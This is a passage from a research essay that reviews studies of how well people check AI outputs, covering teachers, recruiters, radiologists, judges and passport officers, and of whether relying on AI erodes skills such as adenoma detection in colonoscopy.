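*Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study of more than 1,300 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a score of 5 out of 10 and a checklist of what the student had got right and wrong. In some cases the work deserved an 8, so the score was too harsh, and in others it deserved a 2, so the score was too lenient.

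When the score was too harsh, teachers' final marks were 22% further from the correct mark if they thought an AI had given the score than if they thought a colleague had. When the score was too lenient, who they thought had given it made no clear difference.

Teachers seem to have taken strictness as a sign of ability. "When it's being strict, people read that as competence," Rigissa Megalokonomou, one of the researchers, said in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*. Younger teachers, those with postgraduate degrees and those confident with technology deferred most to the harsh AI score. Most teachers said they didn't want to use AI for marking, so a reviewer's stated distrust of AI doesn't reliably predict how carefully she will check it.

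The experiment compared two labels on the same wrong score, so it doesn't show that review was useless. Many teachers corrected at least part of the error. But the checklist made the right mark easy to work out, and a recruiter or benefits officer reviewing a harsh decision rarely has such clear criteria.

### Screening CVs with a biased AI

Recruiters have a harder task, because a biased recommendation can look reasonable. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) recruited 528 people online in the US to screen CVs for 16 occupations. Each shortlist had two white candidates and two from another racial group, about equally qualified, plus a fifth who was clearly unsuitable. All the candidates had men's names. Participants had four minutes to choose three people, and picking three suitable people meant favouring one group.

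The researchers simulated the AI, which let them control its bias. In the moderate condition, they copied the bias that an earlier test had found in real language models. The table gives the results for well-paid jobs, based on their statistical model.

| AI's advice | How often the AI favoured white candidates | How often participants did |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
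| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias towards white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias towards other candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias towards other candidates | 0% | 9% |

Participants copied moderate bias in the AI's recommendations almost exactly and resisted severe bias only slightly. Even people who rated the recommendations as poor were influenced. When the AI strongly favoured non-white candidates for well-paid jobs, these people were about 45 percentage points less likely to favour white candidates than when they had no AI.

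The design gave the AI about as much influence as it could have. The candidates were equally good and time was short, so following the recommendation was a sensible way to break a tie, and most participants had little or no experience of hiring. A recruiter who knew the job well might resist more when the AI recommended a weaker candidate. But many real shortlists contain candidates of similar quality, and a reviewer who sees one shortlist at a time cannot notice that the AI always breaks ties in the same direction.

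Professionals did not detect bias either. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, most of them at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, ran an experiment in which 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI. The professionals were as likely to follow an AI that discriminated as one designed to be fair, according to the European Commission (2025).

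An earlier account by the European Commission (2024) said the professionals "largely ignored AI advice". Both accounts can be true, since people can ignore fair and biased advice equally often. Either way, the reviewers weren't separating good advice from bad. Changing the software helped more than adding a reviewer, because the fair AI reduced gender bias in the final decisions, though not bias by nationality.

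### Radiologists looking for blood clots

The best evidence for human review comes from radiology. The World Economic Forum claims that radiologists overrode an AI in 2% of cases and were right to do so nearly nine times in ten. Those figures come from a study at Northwell Health, a New York hospital group. Iversen (2026), in *AI for pulmonary embolism detection shows high agreement with radiologists*, reports that the researchers examined 32,501 scans from an 18-month period in which radiologists used software from the company Aidoc to look for clots in the lungs.

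The AI and the radiologists agreed on 97.8% of the scans, which leaves about 715 disagreements. Chest imaging specialists reviewed all of them. The published percentages imply roughly these numbers.

| Disagreement | Scans | Radiologist right | AI right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist saw a clot, AI did not | 540 | 485 | 55 |
| AI flagged a clot, radiologist saw none | 175 | 150 | 25 |

The radiologists easily pass the test in both kinds of disagreement. The published paper reports that the AI was right in 11% of disagreements, while AuntMinnie's *Clinical utility study confirms need for strong AI oversight*, which covers a presentation of the same research, gives 23%. Even at 23%, 77% of the overrides would still have been right.

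However, nobody rechecked the scans on which the AI and the radiologist agreed, so a clot that both missed would have counted as a clear scan. The study reports that radiologists using the AI found 99.2% of clots, but the true figure is probably lower. The other 0.8% matches the roughly 25 clots in the table, out of about 3,100, that radiologists missed and the AI caught.

The radiologists also read each scan themselves instead of just approving the AI's answers, and they were better at finding clots than the AI, which missed about 15% of them. A doctor who only glances at an alert before approving it would probably correct far fewer mistakes.

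Another study of the same kind of scan followed radiologists over several years. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues examined 117,063 scans read by 389 radiologists at a US hospital group that introduced a clot-detecting AI between 2019 and 2022. In the first year, radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI flagged, but by the second year this had fallen to 12%.

The radiologists may have learned that the AI was usually right, or they may have stopped checking it carefully. It's impossible to tell which from the study, because no independent panel decided whether the AI or the radiologists were right. Death rates stayed about the same after the radiologists started using the AI, which is mildly reassuring, but even a large change in the number of missed clots might not noticeably change death rates.

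Override rates are also a poor measure of how carefully someone is checking. The researchers recorded how often radiologists moved the cursor over an alert to look at it. One group did so for about 8% of alerts and another for about 45%, but both accepted 81% of the clots that the AI flagged. The first group was probably ignoring the AI and the second checking it closely, yet a hospital that monitored only override rates would see no difference between them.

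Radiologists and an AI can also do better together than either does alone. In *External validation of a commercial AI system for pulmonary embolism detection*, a study of three hospitals, the AI made 43 errors, radiologists made 29, and radiologists working with the AI made 7. The AI's errors were mostly false alarms (36 of 43) and the radiologists' were mostly missed clots (17 of 29), so each could help correct the other's most common kind of error. A radiologist can often dismiss a false alarm by looking at the marked spot, which is much easier than finding a clot nobody has pointed out.

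### Judges and passport officers

Judges have done worse than radiologists. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) estimated that about 90% of the US bail judges it studied did worse than a risk tool when they overrode it, and most of them made overrides that were no better than random. The other 10% beat the tool on both accuracy and fairness, and seem to have made better use of relevant facts that the tool lacked. A court could learn from those judges, but it would first have to measure how well each judge's overrides turned out to identify them.

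People who depart from a score aren't always making a mistake. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) studied Virginia, where judges received a simple points score when sentencing people for certain felonies. Judges gave longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores. The study found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges appeared to use the scores less over time.

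This was partly because the score treated youth as a strong sign of risk, while judges have long treated it as a reason for leniency. If releasing someone who reoffends counts as an error, a judge who releases a 19-year-old because he is less to blame fails the test when he reoffends, even though she may have decided as the law intends. The test works only where people agree on what counts as an error.

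Discretion can also introduce bias. Albright (2019), in *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score*, studied a 2011 Kentucky law that made release without cash bail the default for defendants with low or moderate risk scores. Judges could override the default, and they did so more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with similar moderate scores. Judges in counties with more white residents also followed the new policy more closely. This difference between counties widened the racial gap across the state, and checking one judge's decisions would not have revealed it.

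In face recognition, the reviewer has to pick the right person from a list of lookalikes. *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White and colleagues, 2015) tested how well people do this, using candidate lists from a system that screens passport applications. Students made errors on more than half of the lists for adults, and passport officers who used the system every day did no better. Specially trained facial examiners were about 20 percentage points more accurate. The software has improved a great deal since, but a better algorithm can also produce more convincing lookalikes. A police force that relies on a human check should therefore test its reviewers' accuracy.

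### When people and AI do better together

Studies like these differ in many ways, so it is useful to average over many of them. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone, and the two together. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. This is the meta-analysis that Emanuel and his co-authors cite in JAMA.

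The researchers measured differences with Hedges' *g*, which divides the gap between two averages by the typical spread of individual scores. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.23). The second comparison is strict because, when two scores are close, chance helps determine which is higher, so the higher score tends to overstate how good that person or AI is.

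The average also combines two opposite results. When people alone outperformed the AI alone, the combination did better than either (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and her colleagues illustrate this with an earlier experiment that used the same set-up for different tasks.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
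| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

For every 100 hotel reviews, people introduced four more errors into the AI's answers than they corrected, but for every 100 birds, they corrected 17 more than they introduced. This is probably because people who are good at a task can also tell when the AI is wrong. Unfortunately, this means review works worst where the case for replacing people with AI is strongest, which is similar to the difficulty Green described.

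Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise for generative AI with 420 papers. Again, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (*g* = −0.35). Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons (about 9%) included the AI working alone, which is needed to tell whether the person was adding anything.

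The later result is less certain than the number of papers suggests. AI agents found the papers, read them and extracted the figures, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. The analysis also included only peer-reviewed work, so many of the models in it have probably been replaced.

Both meta-analyses measure only performance, so they leave out other reasons for having a person decide. But if a hospital uses review to improve accuracy, it needs to compare the decisions its doctors make after reviewing the AI's answers with the AI's answers alone, and few studies make that comparison.

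### What makes review better

One remedy is to make reviewers decide before they see the AI's answer. In an experiment with 199 participants, *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this and two other ways of slowing people down. Taken together, the three designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than explanations did. People disliked the most effective designs most.

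Reviewers who decide first may also reject more good advice. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI. Those who recorded their own answer first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. If an AI is right in 900 of 1,000 cases and reviewers become one percentage point less likely to accept any answer, they reject one more wrong answer and nine more correct ones. In the Everett trial of doctors with GPT-4, those who answered first did no better than those who didn't. Deciding first is therefore most promising where the AI is often wrong, or where the review is meant to provide a second, independent opinion.

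Telling reviewers how their cases turned out may help more. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis and found only 10 in which participants were given the correct answers as they went along. The table compares the combination of person and AI with the better of the two alone.

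| | No feedback | Feedback | Difference in *g* |
|---|---|---|---|
| All studies | −0.17 | 0.12 | 0.34 |
| Studies where the AI explained its answers | −0.31 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

(The differences don't exactly match the other columns because a statistical model estimates them separately.) Explanations without feedback may simply make an answer more persuasive, whereas feedback lets people learn which explanations to believe. But none of the 74 papers assigned feedback at random, and both differences are uncertain enough that the true effect could be close to zero. Feedback is hard to provide in hiring because of the selective labels problem.

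The evidence for bias training is weaker. In the CV experiment, some participants first took an implicit association test, which is common in workplace training and measures how quickly people link racial groups with high or low status. Taking the test first shifted choices away from racial stereotypes by about 13%, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. The shift was also in which groups people chose for which jobs, so it doesn't show that they became better at resisting a biased AI.

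Showing the AI's uncertainty has had mixed results. The 2024 meta-analysis found that displaying a confidence score did not significantly change how well people and AI performed together. Expressing doubt in words may help more. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered medical questions, some with the help of an AI search engine. When the AI's answers expressed doubt in the first person, people agreed with them less and were more accurate, though they still accepted some of the AI's wrong answers. Such wording can help only if it appears in the answers that are wrong, and the fact-checking experiment suggests that people will check less carefully when a wrong answer sounds confident.

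Practice with known mistakes may help reviewers catch rare errors. In *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (Wolfe and colleagues, 2007), volunteers missed fewer rare targets if they regularly had short practice sessions with frequent targets and immediate feedback. A hospital could try this by giving radiologists short sets of old scans that the AI had misread. It would also learn what share of the AI's mistakes each radiologist catches, which it can't learn from override records.

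## Does relying on AI weaken human judgement?

A radiologist can learn from scans that an AI misread only if she can read scans herself. She learned to do that by reading thousands of them, work that hospitals are now giving to AI. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* describes the problem as a cycle in which people need expertise to check a machine and practice to keep that expertise, but the machine takes over the work that gives them practice. For example, a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts may stop noticing when an important clause is missing.

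This differs from automation bias, because even a reviewer who checks every answer carefully will miss mistakes she no longer knows how to recognise. Many clinicians are worried about it. In a 2026 survey of US health workers, 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses feared losing skills by relying too much on AI, according to Lenharo (2026), in *Is AI ruining our skills?*

Relying on AI could weaken judgement in three ways:

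- Experienced people lose a skill they once had (deskilling).
- Trainees never acquire the skill.
- People learn the AI's mistakes and keep making them without it.

### The Polish colonoscopy study

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A standard measure of the doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma.

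In late 2021, four Polish clinics introduced ENDO-AID, an Olympus system that marks possible growths on the screen during colonoscopies. It came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies from the three months before the clinics introduced the system with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors had nearly 28 years' experience on average, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

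| | Colonoscopies | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

Detection without AI fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), so chance alone is unlikely to explain the drop. Adjusting for patients' age and sex hardly changed the result.

The last row of the table is puzzling, though. AI raised detection by about 8 points in a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials, yet these doctors found fewer adenomas with AI than they had without it a few months earlier. Either they had become less careful even when the AI was on, or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find.

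The patients may well have been different. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study, and the clinics used the free time to see more people from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have been at lower risk, or busier doctors may have spent less time looking. The researchers had no data on how long each inspection took or on the reason for more than a third of the colonoscopies.

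Detection rates also fell unevenly, by 8 and 12 percentage points at the two clinics that started with the highest rates and by less at the other two. A clinic that has an unusually good three months will often do worse in the next three even if nothing else changes, an effect called regression to the mean. The five women among the 19 doctors account for about two-thirds of the shortfall. Their detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the men's fell from 25.2% to 22.4%. This could be regression to the mean, or the best detectors may have had the most skill to lose.

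A comparison with clinics that had no AI during the same months would have helped separate these explanations, but the study didn't include any.

Even if the AI did cause the decline, three months is a short time to forget a skill built over decades. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors became less motivated and less focused when they had to work without it. That would be a change of habit, which might be easier to reverse than a loss of ability.

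### Contrary results from Norway and Japan

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies between November 2021 and June 2025. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with Medtronic's GI Genius, then without it again. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 mm (a polyp is a growth that may or may not be an adenoma).

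| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may be temporary, since when the researchers measured the Polish doctors' unaided work, those doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it.

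The Norwegian trial doesn't rule out deskilling. For the experienced doctors, the results are compatible with a fall from 28% to about 23%, which is nearly as large as the one in Poland. The less experienced doctors had about 17 months' more practice by the last phase, which could have hidden a loss of skill. The trial also didn't count polyps under 5 mm, so it would have missed any decline in spotting small ones. That may matter less for patients, since doctors in Poland found as many advanced adenomas (those most likely to become cancer) per colonoscopy as before.

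*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura et al., 2025) studied a Japanese hospital that installed AI in half of its colonoscopy rooms. Over three years, detection in the other rooms did not decline, and doctors who started with high detection rates improved. The hospital, like the Polish clinics, kept using AI throughout, so the idea that deskilling fades once AI is gone can't explain why the two results differ. However, the study covered only one hospital, and the research team included developers of the AI, as the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* points out.

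The evidence that AI has made experienced doctors worse is therefore weak. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review published in October 2026, found direct evidence of deskilling from medical AI only in the Polish study. But these studies lasted months or a few years, and longer reliance may do more damage. Lenharo describes a 2018 study of accountants who had used non-AI automated software for more than a decade. By the time they lost access to it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

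### Trainees who never learn the skill

The AI company Anthropic ran a randomised trial in which 52 software engineers did a basic coding task, half of them with an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards on what they had learned, those who had used the assistant averaged 50% and the others 67%. The assistant users did particularly badly on questions about finding errors in code, the skill they would need to check an AI's work. The trial measured learning from one task, so it doesn't show what happens over a whole training programme.

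Small studies of medical trainees have been more encouraging. *Artificial intelligence in radiology education* describes a study in which 12 radiology residents learned to classify breast ultrasound images. Those who trained with AI scored 52 on average, compared with 54 for those taught by an expert and 38 for those who studied alone. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that doctors trained with AI later performed better colonoscopies than those trained without it, but the study covered only six doctors and wasn't randomised.

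Whether relying on AI weakens human judgement probably depends on what the AI does. An engineer who gets finished code can complete the task without understanding it, but a trainee who classifies an image before seeing the AI's answer has to think about the image. A hospital that introduces AI to save time will usually want the AI to do the work, while a teacher will usually want students to try first.

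### Learning the machine's mistakes

Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, tested whether people keep making an AI's errors after they stop using it. Volunteers judged whether pictures of tissue samples showed an invented disease, based on which of two colours of cell was more common. Some had advice from a simulated AI that was right about 50 of 60 samples and wrong about the other ten, which all had the same 40/60 mix of dark and light cells.

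In the first experiment, with 169 students, those who used the AI misjudged 2.2 of these ten samples on average, compared with 0.7 for those who didn't. In the second, 199 people then judged another 25 samples without AI. Those who had used the AI earlier kept making the AI's mistake.

These volunteers had only just learned the task, so they had little experience to judge the AI's advice by. A doctor with years of practice might resist better, although experience only partly protected the radiologists who graded mammograms with planted errors. The same effect may also occur in real clinics. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, cite a case study in which clinicians' own decisions changed after they had repeatedly seen an AI model's predictions.

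### If the machine is always there

Losing a skill may not matter if nobody needs it any more. Nabil Chehade, a surgeon at the MetroHealth hospital system in Ohio, used to worry that younger colleagues trained in laparoscopic (keyhole) and robotic surgery wouldn't know how to open the abdomen to fix a complication. Fifteen or 20 years later, he says in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026), surgeons can deal with many of those complications without opening the abdomen. Robert Wachter makes a similar point about the stethoscope, which made older ways of examining the heart and lungs unnecessary.

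The colonoscopy figures show when this reply works. Let $s$ be the share of colonoscopies done with AI, $g$ the points that AI adds to the detection rate, and $d$ the points that doctors lose when they work without it, both measured from the rate before AI arrived. Introducing AI raises detection overall if

$$s \times g > (1 - s) \times d$$

If AI raises detection by 8.1 points, as the meta-analysis found, and doctors lose 6 points when they work without it, AI raises detection overall only if they use it in more than 43% of colonoscopies. But Budzyń and colleagues point out that the trials may have overstated the gain, because doctors in the comparison groups may already have become worse at working without AI. If that accounts for 6 of the 8.1 points, the true gain is 2.1 points, and doctors would have to use AI in more than 74% of colonoscopies. If the Polish figures are taken at face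 value, AI doesn't raise detection however often it is used, since doctors using it found fewer adenomas than before.

In US veterans' hospitals, about three-quarters of 124 surveyed doctors used AI in more than 80% of their screening and follow-up colonoscopies, according to the American Gastroenterological Association's *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*. That is above both thresholds. Calafiore (2026), in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, reports that the study behind the survey covered over 334,000 colonoscopies and found that AI raised detection whatever the doctor's skill. For routine colonoscopies, then, better detection may justify some loss of unaided skill.

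The average is a poor guide to emergencies, however. If the AI fails for a day, a clinic can postpone its colonoscopies, but a hospital can't postpone treating sepsis. A new disease is harder to deal with than an outage, because the software may be running normally while giving poor advice. When the University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts early in the COVID-19 pandemic, its staff could still recognise a deteriorating patient, but staff who had always waited for an alert might have struggled.

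Somebody also has to check that the AI still works. Omer Ahmad, a London gastroenterologist, argues that AI differs from earlier tools in this way, because distribution shift can make an algorithm less accurate over time (Rosenbluth, in *¿La IA hace que los médicos se vuelvan peores?*, reports his and Wachter's views). A surgeon can usually see that an operation has gone wrong, but a doctor who depends on AI to find adenomas won't know when both have missed one. If the people checking the AI have learned to make the same mistakes, they will also mark its wrong answers as correct.

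Auditing an AI system and coping with an outage require different numbers of skilled people. A small group of experts could audit a system used in hundreds of hospitals, provided they regularly work without it. Coping with an outage requires someone on every shift who can do the job unaided.

### Ways to keep the skill

Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and Norwegian studies, told Lenharo, "There is no established solution against deskilling right now."

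The most common proposal is regular work without AI. The World Economic Forum article compares this to the rule that pilots must regularly fly without autopilot, and says employers should require it instead of leaving it to individuals. But the Polish doctors still did 47% of their colonoscopies without AI after it was introduced, and their unaided detection fell anyway. Unaided detection did not fall at the Japanese hospital, which had AI in half the rooms. Neither study compared doctors who did different amounts of unaided work, so they can't show how much is enough, or whether it helps at all.

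Another proposal is to make trainees learn the task before they get the AI. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a 2026 guide for people who perform ultrasound scans, says training should preserve the ability to scan and interpret images unaided, though it acknowledges no direct evidence of deskilling in that profession. Banner Health, a US hospital group, examines every AI tool before trainees can use it, according to Dyrda (2026) in *The AI blind spot reckoning in academic medicine*. Learning first should help trainees acquire the skill but may not help them keep it, since the Polish doctors had decades of experience before they used AI.

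One remedy researchers have tested is having learners evaluate and correct AI's answers with a doctor. *ChatGPT-4o with faculty guidance outperforms AI-only and traditional learning in ultrasonography training* reports a randomised trial of 45 first-year residents in China in autumn 2025. Those who studied with ChatGPT and did this for an hour a week performed better than those who used either ChatGPT alone or textbooks and medical websites. The weekly session replaced an hour of private study, so extra time doesn't explain the result.

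The other remedy is to warn people that AI can make mistakes. In Vicente and Matute's 2026 experiments, students told that the AI was wrong 20% of the time copied fewer of its mistakes, both while using it and afterwards, than students told that it was right 80% of the time. A general warning about errors and bias also helped. But people who used the AI after a warning still made more errors than people who worked without AI.

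Budzyń and colleagues want randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor works for a period with AI and a period without it, in random order. A trial could also vary how much unaided practice doctors get. If AI really does raise detection by 8 percentage points, doctors would find adenomas in about eight fewer of every 100 patients they examine without it. They could avoid some of these missed adenomas by practising on recorded colonoscopies, with the AI's markings hidden until they have given their own answer.
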